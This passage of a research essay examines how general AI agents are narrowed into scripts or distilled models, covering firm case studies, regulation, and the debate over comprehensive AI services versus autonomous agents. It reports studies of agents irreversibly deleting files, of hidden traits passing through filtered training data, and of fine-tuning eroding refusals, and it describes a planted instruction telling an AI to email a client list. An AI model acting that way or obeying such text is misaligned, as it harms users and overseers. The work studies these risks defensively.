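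Besides stability, Intercom had a competitive reason to train a model. The company argues that a firm using the same general model as its competitors has no lasting advantage over them. That reason would apply even if customers' questions changed every month.

Few companies have enough work to copy this. Intercom had a 60-person AI group when it launched Apex. If each person cost $250,000 a year, the group would cost $15 million, or about 14 cents for each of Fin's roughly 100 million conversations a year. A company with 10,000 conversations a week would pay almost $29 per conversation for the same group. The group does other work too, so these figures overstate the cost of the models, but the smaller company would still pay far more per conversation.

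### Cursor specialises, then broadens

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a software engineering model from Cursor, which makes programming tools. The company trained an open general model, Kimi K2.5, first on more code and then on realistic programming tasks. Kimi has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, so Composer 2 is still a large model, though a specialised one.

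The specialisation appears to have worked. In July 2026 Cursor published results from its own benchmark of programming tasks. Composer 2.5, the next version, scored 63.2% at an average cost of $0.55 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 63.8% but cost $7.59, nearly 14 times as much. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% and cost $18.02. A developer would have had good reason to choose Composer for routine work, but might still have paid for Fable to solve a hard problem.

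Programming hadn't become a stable task, though. Cursor bases its benchmark on its engineers' real sessions, and the tasks in the third version were more than twice as large as those in the first. Developers had also begun to use agents to analyse data and monitor experiments. Cursor had enough programming work to justify a specialised model even while that work was changing.

Cursor then trained a more general model, Grok 4.5, jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data was deliberately broader, and the model was Cursor's first for work beyond software engineering, including finance and law. Cursor kept offering Composer 2.5 and promised more models of that size. By November, it was advertising its newest model, in *Introducing Grok 4.7*, for both programming and general office work.

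Ownership may explain the change better than programmers' needs do. SpaceXAI had bought Cursor before the release of Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that sells a general model has its own reasons to put one in its products. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November.

Companies may also want their own models so that they depend less on suppliers. IDC (2026) describes how OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor reduced Cursor's direct access to OpenAI's models. A firm that relies on a competitor's models has a reason to own a model, general or specialised, even if that model is no better or cheaper.

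### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

The strongest evidence against narrowing by training is OpenAI's announcement on 7 May 2026 that it would close the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. Organisations that had never used the service lost access that day. Those that had used it but hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

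The service had once been popular. OpenAI had earlier reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models follow instructions much better and prompting is now cheaper and faster. This matches what Pan and colleagues heard from the teams that chose not to train.

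Falling demand may only partly explain why OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer complained that customers could tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were both old by then. A tuned GPT-4.1 had to compete with an untuned GPT-5.5, so customers might have stopped tuning even if they still wanted specialised models. Another developer suspected that OpenAI was short of computing capacity. Neither had inside knowledge, but the first explanation relies only on public information.

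Sawers notes that businesses could still tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, and anyone can train an open-weight model. Microsoft also still offered tuning for some OpenAI models, and advertised itself as the only remaining provider for two of them.

Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, says a few companies such as Cursor are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the harness (the prompts, tools and tests around the model). If that is right, fewer firms could train models even as specialised models do more work. Fin alone, for example, handles more conversations than thousands of small customers might.

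In *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, Breunig (2026) adds that general models may be getting narrower too. Large AI companies concentrate on a handful of uses and train their models to work with their own harnesses. Customers whose work resembles those uses would need to do less tuning, and those with unusual work might need to do more.

The closure also shows that a tuned model can disappear even if its task hasn't changed. OpenAI runs each tuned model only until it retires the base model. For example, it scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to stop in October 2026. A script on the owner's computer and a downloaded open-weight model don't have this problem.

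OpenAI's decision to close Agent Builder, a visual tool for arranging an agent's steps, is much harder to interpret. OpenAI announced on 3 June that the tool would shut down on 30 November, and offered customers a toolkit for writing agents in code and a type of agent inside ChatGPT as replacements. Customers who want a fixed sequence of steps can still write one in code. OpenAI also announced the end of its tools for storing prompts and running evaluations that day, so it may simply have been reducing the number of products it had to maintain.

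### General models that absorb specialised ones

According to the same schedule, in July 2026 OpenAI shut down ten of its own specialised models for programming, research, web search and operating a computer, and recommended a general model to replace each one. For speech and images, it recommended newer specialised models.

| Retired or retiring models | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Five Codex models for programming | GPT-5.6, a general model, in one of two versions |
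| Two models for long research tasks | GPT-5.6 |
| Two models for searching the web | GPT-5.6 |
| One model for operating a computer through its screen | GPT-5.6 |
| Older models for speech and transcription | Newer models for speech and transcription |
| Older models for images | GPT Image 2 |

OpenAI combined its specialised models for work that is mostly reading, reasoning and using tools, and kept separate models for work that takes in or produces sound or pictures. Its recommendations don't show what its customers did, and it saves money by maintaining fewer models. But programming is one of the largest uses of AI, so OpenAI would be unlikely to drop its specialised programming models if they still had a large advantage.

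In some scientific work, general models have not replaced specialised ones. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed paired general reasoning models with models for a particular field, such as chemistry.

Better models can also replace parts of their scaffolding, the fixed program around them. During a long job, an agent's record of its work may grow too large for the model to read at once. A common solution is to summarise the record with a separate prompt. Cursor instead trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries during the job, and rewarded the summaries that led to good results. The model then made fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than it did with the separate prompt.

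Removing specialised parts can make an agent worse at first. Sawers reports that GitHub's automatic code reviewer got worse when the company moved it to a set of shared tools. After engineers rewrote its instructions, its accuracy improved and its costs fell by 20%.

Whether a better model makes a piece of scaffolding unnecessary depends on what the scaffolding is for. The summarising prompt compensated for something the model did badly, so it was no longer needed once the model improved. The transfer limit in Salesforce's example enforces a rule that the bank wants in every case, and that rule is just as important with a better model. A better model would probably mark the right code changes without Larson's script, but the script would still be faster and cheaper, and Larson expects to keep using scripts as models improve.

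Companies could therefore remove some fixed structure and add more at the same time. Counting an agent's fixed steps wouldn't distinguish these changes, because a summarising prompt and a transfer limit would count the same.

### What would show a trend

To find out whether agents become narrow fixed policies, someone would have to follow the same tasks for a year or more. For each task, they would need to record whether a model or a program chose the steps, which model did the work, how often the task ran, how often it failed, and when it went back to an agent. Malik's eight months of figures from Microsoft's network platform come closest, but they cover one organisation and give only totals.

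Companies that sell access to models have plenty of usage data, but it would be misleading evidence of whether agents become fixed policies. Once a task runs entirely on code, it makes no model calls, so the supplier can't distinguish it from a task the customer abandoned. The supplier could see a shift from large models to small ones, but that wouldn't show that agents had become narrow, because small models can also be general. Logs kept by the firms running the agents are a better source, but firms rarely publish them.

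Repeated surveys could also miss the trend, because companies keep starting new tasks. Suppose every task runs on an agent for its first six months and then moves to a script. If the number of tasks a firm starts doubles every six months, the newest tasks always make up about half of the total. Two surveys a year apart would both show agents handling about half of the firm's tasks, even though every task moves to a script after six months.

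New deployments may well be growing at about that rate. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Actual growth may differ from the forecast, but even half as much would be enough to hide a lot of narrowing.

Follow-up research hasn't solved this problem so far. Su reviewed 234 conference talks about agents, including accounts of how organisations moved from experiments to regular use, but speakers tend to present their successes. The two interview studies from 2026 cover software engineering and include each company at only one stage. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, which would at least provide records of what the agents do instead of people's descriptions.

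An easier first step would be to go back to the 20 teams from 2025 and ask which decisions their agents made then that code makes now, and which have moved from code to agents. The researchers would also need to ask why each decision moved, since companies have different reasons. Larson's scripts replaced a model that made mistakes, while Intercom wanted an advantage over its competitors.

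## Checking and certifying a narrowed system

A firm may also move decisions out of a model because code is easier to check. Malik argues that each step from agent to fixed code preserves or improves every safety property that Microsoft's network platform tracks. The table lists the four properties beside the problems that can remain.

| Property | What changes as a playbook moves from agent to code | What can still go wrong |
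|---|---|---|
| Audit | Nothing, since every run leaves a full trace | The trace of a coded run contains no reasoning |
| Reproducibility | It rises from about 50% to 100% | A mistake recurs in every similar case |
| Limits on damage | Checks on the format of each action replace a person's approval, and then code that someone can verify in advance replaces those | Nobody looks at the individual case |
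| Compliance | It stops depending on a person being present and becomes part of the playbook | Someone has to update every playbook when a rule changes |

Malik prefers checks before a run to checks during it. This is reasonable for most network repairs, because an engineer who approves a hundred restarts a day may stop reading the requests. But an engineer might also know that a hospital is moving its records that evening, and the code will account for this only if its programmer thought of it.

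Reproducibility is also different from correctness, which isn't among the four properties. Suppose an agent gets one case in ten wrong, at random. If its owner runs it three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 3%. Rerunning a script with the same error rate doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answers to the same customers every time. Once someone notices the script's mistakes, though, they are easier to fix, since one correction covers them all.

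The platform bases a playbook's freedom to act on its own record, so a more capable model doesn't automatically bring more freedom. This is a sensible rule for any certifier, though Malik concedes that a playbook can be promoted too early if too few cases have been observed.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of code that behaved consistently. Its router took customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market. The router still contained a function that Knight no longer used. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had moved the feature that stopped child orders once the parent order was filled, and never retested the code.

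In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician failed to copy it to one server, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders for the programme triggered the old function on that server, and the function couldn't detect when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator.

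The function was reproducible, and the records were good enough for the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) to reconstruct the morning. The order describes 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned an error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to stop the trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too.

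Restoring the previous version of a misbehaving workflow, as Knight did and many firms would, is safe only if that version still works with everything around it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. At Knight, a separate program could have cut the connection when the number of shares sent out exceeded the number ordered.

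Speed made the error much more expensive. An agent that spent five seconds on each order would have sent about 540 orders in the same 45 minutes. A firm that replaces a slow agent with fast code therefore needs a limit on how much the code can do before someone checks it, even if the code makes fewer mistakes.

### What a reviewer can check before a run

A reviewer can list what a compiled workflow might do. In the alarm workflow, a model chooses which alarm the user means and whether to move it earlier or later. If the first choice has six permitted answers and the second has two, a tester can try all 12 combinations. An agent that makes eight calls and chooses among 20 operations each time has about 26 billion possible sequences, before counting the values it passes to each operation.

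Sabouri and colleagues divide the testing of such programs into three parts. Ordinary software tests cover the code. The model calls need repeated trials, because their answers can vary, and metamorphic tests, which change an input in a way that should have a known effect. For instance, replacing "LA" with "Los Angeles" should select the same sheet. The third part is checking that the code can handle every value a model call is allowed to return, including rare ones.

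A tester who tries every answer can still miss some values. For example, a 30-minute delay works for an alarm at 7:00, but it moves an alarm at 23:50 into the next day, so the tester has to think of trying times close to midnight.

The owner can also restrict a workflow's permissions. A workflow that only reads and sets alarms can run under an account without access to payments. An agent can have a restricted account too, but its owner doesn't know in advance which operations the agent will need, and so is under pressure to allow more.

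None of these checks shows that the workflow has the right goal. The workflow could switch off the medication alarm and still pass all 12 tests, so a reviewer also needs a description of the task from its owner.

### Fewer openings for hidden instructions

Agents read text that strangers have written, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent. With the rental workbook in Sabouri and colleagues' example, a fraudulent listing could include a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to email the client list to a certain address. The agent reads the listing in the same stream of text as its owner's request, so it might comply if it has an email tool.

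The compiled program uses a model only to check whether the listing looks like a scam, and accepts only yes or no as an answer. The hidden sentence could change that answer, but it couldn't make the program send an email. Each time the compiler replaces a model call with code, it removes another chance for hidden text to change a model's answer.

The attacker can still get a scam marked as safe, which may be the whole aim. Replacing the model with a fixed rule doesn't prevent this either, because a fraudster can write a listing that avoids the rule. If the model writes the closing message as free text, it might also copy in a malicious link for a person to click.

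Compilation can also be attacked, because the compiler is usually an agent that reads old traces, and those traces contain the same untrusted text. A successful attack could add an unwanted step to the program, which would then run every week. Someone should therefore review the finished code even if every run it came from looked harmless.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A distilled model has no list of branches to review. Its owner might inspect the training data instead, but data that looks harmless can carry unwanted traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any list that contained anything else. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, one such copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%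 before the training. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Let the student start with weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is a small change that includes the love of owls. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this step and d is

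d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher can't move the student away from it in this approximation, and usually moves it closer. If the two models start from different weights, d is no longer small and the argument fails.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student has to associate the same patterns with the same preferences as the teacher does. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without a shared start, though it was usually much weaker. They counted a student as affected if its preference exceeded that of every comparison student.

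| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the second group, one student's preference still rose by 61 points. These models were tiny, many with 160 million parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the models firms use.

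The effect can also depend on how the owner tests for it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when tested with the background instructions used in training, but in 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. The researchers conclude that the effect is fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, but Tang and colleagues found it after full training. Fragility is only partly reassuring, because a trait that disappears under the inspector's prompt may return under the firm's.

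For agents, the trait could be a dangerous habit. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They trained student models on the remaining plans and tested them in a setting where they could carry out their actions. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of test runs, compared with 6% for the original model and 11% for students of a teacher trained in the same format to choose reversible actions.

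A second AI that checked the filtered plans for destructive intent removed only one of 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer. The first filter may have made the students less safe, because it removed whole groups of tasks and so changed what they practised. Results varied greatly between training runs. In a simpler test, three students trained in the same way chose a destructive action first 9%, 38% and 60% of the time. Explicit prohibitions mostly still worked, so clear rules in the prompt would reduce the danger.

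*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise found that removing harmful actions from agents' training data left the misalignment in place.

On-policy distillation can also pass on a teacher's misalignment, even though the student writes all the text itself. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 7% of the time and trained a copy that gave them 83% of the time. Students of the misaligned copy reached 58% by imitating its harmless answers and 67% by on-policy distillation. When the training material was maths problems, both figures were about 25%. Training with an aligned teacher reversed the misalignment under every method.

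An owner therefore learns more by testing the teacher than by reading its output. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, where a bad habit can appear. Choosing a student from another model family should also help. But in their simpler test, a Qwen student of the Llama teacher still chose destructive actions 26% of the time, up from 16%.

### Safeguards lost in ordinary training

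Further training can also make a student model less safe when its teacher has no unsafe behaviour to pass on, because the training may weaken the student's refusals. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused to explain how to rob a bank. After further training on 1,600 ordinary examples of following instructions, it began to plan the robbery. When it was instead given the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

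Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, report this case among 138 models they trained on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction data caused nearly all of these failures, while maths and medical questions mostly left refusals intact. That is encouraging for narrow training, but a narrow subject does not guarantee safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety after training on the same maths problems, including in the same Llama model.

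Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. Certifying a training recipe would therefore give little assurance, and an inspector would have to test the deployed model itself.

Distillation has the same side effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on harmless instructions. On one test of harmful requests, a Llama student's failure rate rose from 12% to 40% when the training text used the model's usual chat formatting, and to 30% when it was plain text. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that were trained to copy a safer teacher's answers in order to improve their safety, but became easier to manipulate.

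*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that all five models completed more harmful tasks after training on harmless web or coding work. Llama went from completing 24% of harmful web tasks to 62%, while its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. Qwen went from 14% to 57% even though it refused slightly more often after training, so much of its increase must have come from greater skill at using websites. A safety test that counts only completed harmful tasks can't show whether a model became less cautious or more capable, so it should count refusals too.

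Training on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The risk looks smaller than early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on details as minor as answer length. A firm that distils ordinary office work has little reason to expect it unless the traces it trains on include misconduct.

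If a student model stops refusing harmful requests, the risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. A student that reads invoices has almost no way to help someone commit a crime if code rejects any output except a date. The same student needs its safeguards if the public can chat with it.

Cao and colleagues' results also suggest a possible repair. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all 138 trained models, even where the models had stopped refusing. An owner with access to the weights might be able to use such a classifier as a guard, though the researchers didn't test that.

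### Abilities a student can leave behind

Distillation can also remove abilities that an owner doesn't want. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean. They then trained it to give almost the same answers as a second model, which had never been trained on Korean. A little further training on Korean brought the first model's ability back. But when they trained a new model, with random starting weights, to copy the second model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the second model did.

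The two students behaved alike, so ordinary tests of their answers would not have told them apart. To find out what a model could easily relearn, an inspector has to ask how its owner made it or try to retrain it.

In practice, nobody has a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing unlearning methods to suppress the ability in a model, then distilled that model into a fresh one. This made the ability much harder to recover. To save computation, they also tried starting the student partway between the suppressed model and random weights:

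starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the distillation. On small artificial tasks, the method at its strongest matched a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80% of the computing that retraining took. When the method was used to remove weapons-related knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter model, the model's score on a general test fell by about five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

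Most firms won't get this benefit by accident, because they start from a small pretrained model that has its own unwanted abilities. Removing those abilities by directly editing the model is still difficult. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that a little training could undo minor edits, while more extensive edits damaged related skills.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that do safety-critical work, but warns that the methods for doing so aren't always reliable or competitive. A compiled workflow is the simplest case, since a program that can only set alarms has no knowledge of chemistry that would need to be removed.

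### What people stop seeing and practising

An agent's trace usually includes written reasoning. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but it sometimes reveals a misunderstanding before it causes harm. A script produces no written reasoning, but this matters little if someone can read its code. A distilled model trained to give only answers is the hardest to review because it provides neither reasoning nor readable code.

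Moving work off a hosted model also removes an outside observer. Large AI companies look for misuse in the requests they receive and can close an account. Nobody outside the firm sees what a local script or a downloaded model does. That privacy may be why a firm moves confidential work, but the firm then has to monitor for misuse itself.

The number of systems grows as well. A firm with 500 workflows may have some whose authors left years ago, much like the old function in Knight's router. Each workflow needs a named owner, a record of where it runs, and a date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Expiry dates would occasionally interrupt useful work, but they would also make someone check whether the workflow still had a purpose.

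People lose practice too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the cases designers couldn't automate, while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. Suppose ten engineers handle 1,000 incidents a month, or 100 each. If fixed playbooks take over 99% of the incidents, each engineer handles one a month, and it is likely to be hard.

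Evidence from medicine supports the concern. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Full automation would leave doctors even less practice than this AI, which only assisted them.

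Using a general agent as the fallback avoids part of this problem, since a model with fixed weights doesn't lose skill from lack of practice. The person who approves its unusual repairs still gets out of practice. Firms could train staff on simulated incidents, as airlines do with pilots, or send them a share of routine cases, though handling those cases by hand would reduce the savings.

### What regulators approve

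Safety regulators mostly approve a particular version of a system for a particular use, which suits narrow, fixed systems. In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. A language model with frozen weights can fail the first condition if it samples its words randomly.

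In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so developers no longer need a new application for every significant change. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, an AI developer's plan has to describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. A hospital's supplier could then retrain a narrow model to work with new scanners without returning to the FDA, as long as the changes stayed within the plan. Adapting the model to a different disease would normally require a new submission.

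Aviation is stricter about learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, but not those that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates static "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

Conventional aircraft software undergoes checks that would have caught Knight's mistake. Under the DO-178C standard, developers should trace code to its requirements, measure which parts the tests exercise, remove code with no purpose, and show that deliberately disabled code can't run by accident. These checks suit a compiled workflow well but reveal little about a neural network. Nearly everything a network has learned is in its weights, so one test can run almost every line of its program.

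The EU's AI Act treats changes to a model separately from changes to a system that uses it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general model becomes responsible as a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the same model, computing is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the original learned from 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion. A firm that fine-tunes it on 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each uses 200 million tokens, about 17,000 times fewer than the threshold.

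Most firms that narrow a model will therefore avoid those duties, but they may still take on others. The Act classes ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, so a firm that adapts a general system to do this becomes the provider of a high-risk system, no matter how little training it did. Later changes can require a new assessment unless the provider planned for them in the original one, much as under the FDA's approach.

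The Act is less clear about a compiled workflow that never calls a model. Its introduction excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. A script that an AI compiler wrote doesn't obviously qualify for this exclusion, although it may be identical to one a programmer would have written. A person who reviews and adopts the rules might count as having defined them, but the wording doesn't settle this.

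The cost of approval also affects when narrowing saves money. If each change to the task requires a new $50,000 approval and the narrowed system saves 50 cents per run, it needs 100,000 runs between changes to cover the approval alone. A task that changes often may never run that many times between changes. A general agent may be unable to get approval for the same work, in which case the firm may have to leave the task to people.

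## Where general capability remains and what risk stays with it

A firm can win approval for a workflow and still depend on the general agent that wrote it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI as a whole could work this way. General ability would sit in the process that develops AI systems, while each system it produces could do one bounded job. Drexler was arguing against a common picture in which advanced AI arrives as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can learn any task, improves itself and pursues its own goals.

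### General ability as a process

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a training method or building a benchmark.
2. AI can gradually take over human tasks. The tasks of AI research are human tasks too, so AI will speed up its own development.
3. General intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities. A set of services that can build any new service on request therefore has it, even if no single service does.
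4. The products can be stable. A product needn't contain the machinery that built it, and its developer can test it before release.
5. An AGI agent would therefore offer little that people couldn't get more easily, and more safely, from services.

In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler sums up the third step by saying that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) serves the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

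The fourth step depends on separating learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert, and developers routinely train a model, freeze it and ship it. A frozen product with a set job is close to a narrow fixed policy, but its competence can still be broad. Drexler's main example is a translation service that might know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler's model could therefore be right even if nobody compiled or distilled anything. A program that calls a frontier model to read one date from an invoice already fits it.

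Drexler presents the model partly as a description and partly as a recommendation. The fourth step claims only that products can be bounded. Whether firms will keep them bounded depends on the incentives described in the fifth step.

### The pull towards autonomy

Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that incentives favour agent AIs over tool AIs. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, as a route planner does, while an agent AI carries it out.

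Part of the argument concerns speed. If a person's approval takes a fraction h of the time a decision needs, and the software becomes s times faster at the rest, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. When approval takes half the time, software that is 100 times faster doesn't quite double the overall speed. Removing the person as well makes the process 200 times faster. Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. The players at first chose most of the moves, then chose among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

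This is a good argument for autonomy, but it doesn't show that the autonomous system has to be general. The compiled alarm workflow removes the person as completely as the agent does, and is much faster. Branwen mentions Knight Capital as a firm that couldn't have many people checking its trades, but Knight's router was an ordinary fixed program. A firm that fully followed this incentive could end up with narrow policies that nobody supervises.

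Branwen also argues that a system learns better when it can act, because it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and when to stop. An agent can decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as any tool. This comparison leaves out cost. On the alarm task, the agent did about as well as the workflow but cost about 50 times as much to run. Choosing what to learn next also helps most while there is still a lot to learn.

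Branwen's second argument therefore applies mainly to new tasks and to AI development. Its conflict with Drexler's view is greatest over AI development, which Drexler expects loosely connected services to do without any self-improving agent in charge.

### Tasks that are hard to divide

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, broadly accepts that services will be able to replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before a single superhuman agent exists. Ngo disagrees about what comes next, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually and that weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

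For example, it is hard to see how one service could understand Drexler's ideas while another wrote Ngo's essay about them. Writing the essay required an overall impression of the ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as Ngo wrote. Different tasks also require many of the same mental abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

A person or a system also has to combine the services for each new task. An overseer that could do this for any task would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, and if it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo adds that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the firm has no reason to keep the executive. The firm might then give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that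 this would be dangerous.

Drexler expects less pressure to hand over strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate the advice. The speed formula partly supports this. If a decision takes a week and carrying it out takes six months, removing the week saves only about 4% of the total time. But the formula doesn't account for a rival whose AI makes better decisions than people do.

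### Which steps the evidence reaches

There is good evidence that AI can build fixed products and then leave them to run. AlphaEvolve found the rule that Google's Borg software uses to place jobs, and stored playbooks now handle most incidents on Malik's network platform at Microsoft. These examples support the fourth step, but they don't show how much of the world's work could be done this way.

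The third step has held up only partly. A single general model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so general ability doesn't have to come from a collection of specialised services. The compiler in García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment was a general agent running on the same model as the agent it replaced. General ability was in the development process, as Drexler proposed, but also in one model, as Ngo's argument about shared abilities would suggest.

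Ngo suggested that services might come first because AI might learn to imitate lawyers, for example, from large numbers of court documents without learning to reason in general ways. This explanation has held up less well because current models can attempt many tasks from a description alone.

The evidence on the fifth step is ambiguous. Firms clearly find general agents worth buying. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. But sales of agents that run on frozen weights and stop when they finish a request are weak evidence of demand for the self-modifying agents Drexler had in mind.

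### Four jobs that remain

A firm that narrowed every task it could would still need general agents for four jobs.

| Job | When it arises | Access the agent needs | How far a mistake can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a new task | No workflow covers the request | Broad, since nobody knows which operations the task will take | One case, and any workflow that a compiler builds from the run |
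| Write a workflow | The task has recurred often enough | Past traces and a copy of the system for testing | Every run of the workflow |
| Repair a workflow | A test or guard fails | The program, its tests and the changed system | Every run after the repair |
| Take an exception | A case fails a guard | Live accounts, often with more powers than the workflow has | Usually one case, but an unusual one |

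There are examples of all four. Malik's agents explore new incidents, García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler writes workflows, AutoRPA repairs scripts, and PreAct returns control to an agent when a screen check fails. These examples come from different systems, so the claim that most organisations would need all four is an inference.

The first three jobs fit Drexler's model fairly well, since its development services include interpreting requests and building, testing, monitoring and upgrading systems. Handling exceptions fits less well, because the agent works on a real customer's case, often immediately and with money involved. A firm that uses a general agent as its fallback therefore uses general capability in daily operation as well as in development.

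### Fifty runs in a thousand

A hypothetical online shop processes 1,000 refund tasks a day. A workflow completes 950 of them, all refunds of up to $50 to the card the customer used. The other 50 are exceptions, such as closed cards, large orders and customers who say someone else used their account. A general agent handles these, and it can refund any amount, change account details and write to customers.

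| | Workflow | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 950 | 50 |
| Different kinds of case | 1 | 40 |
| Operations it may use | 2 | 12 |
| Chance of a mistake per run | 0.1% | 2% |
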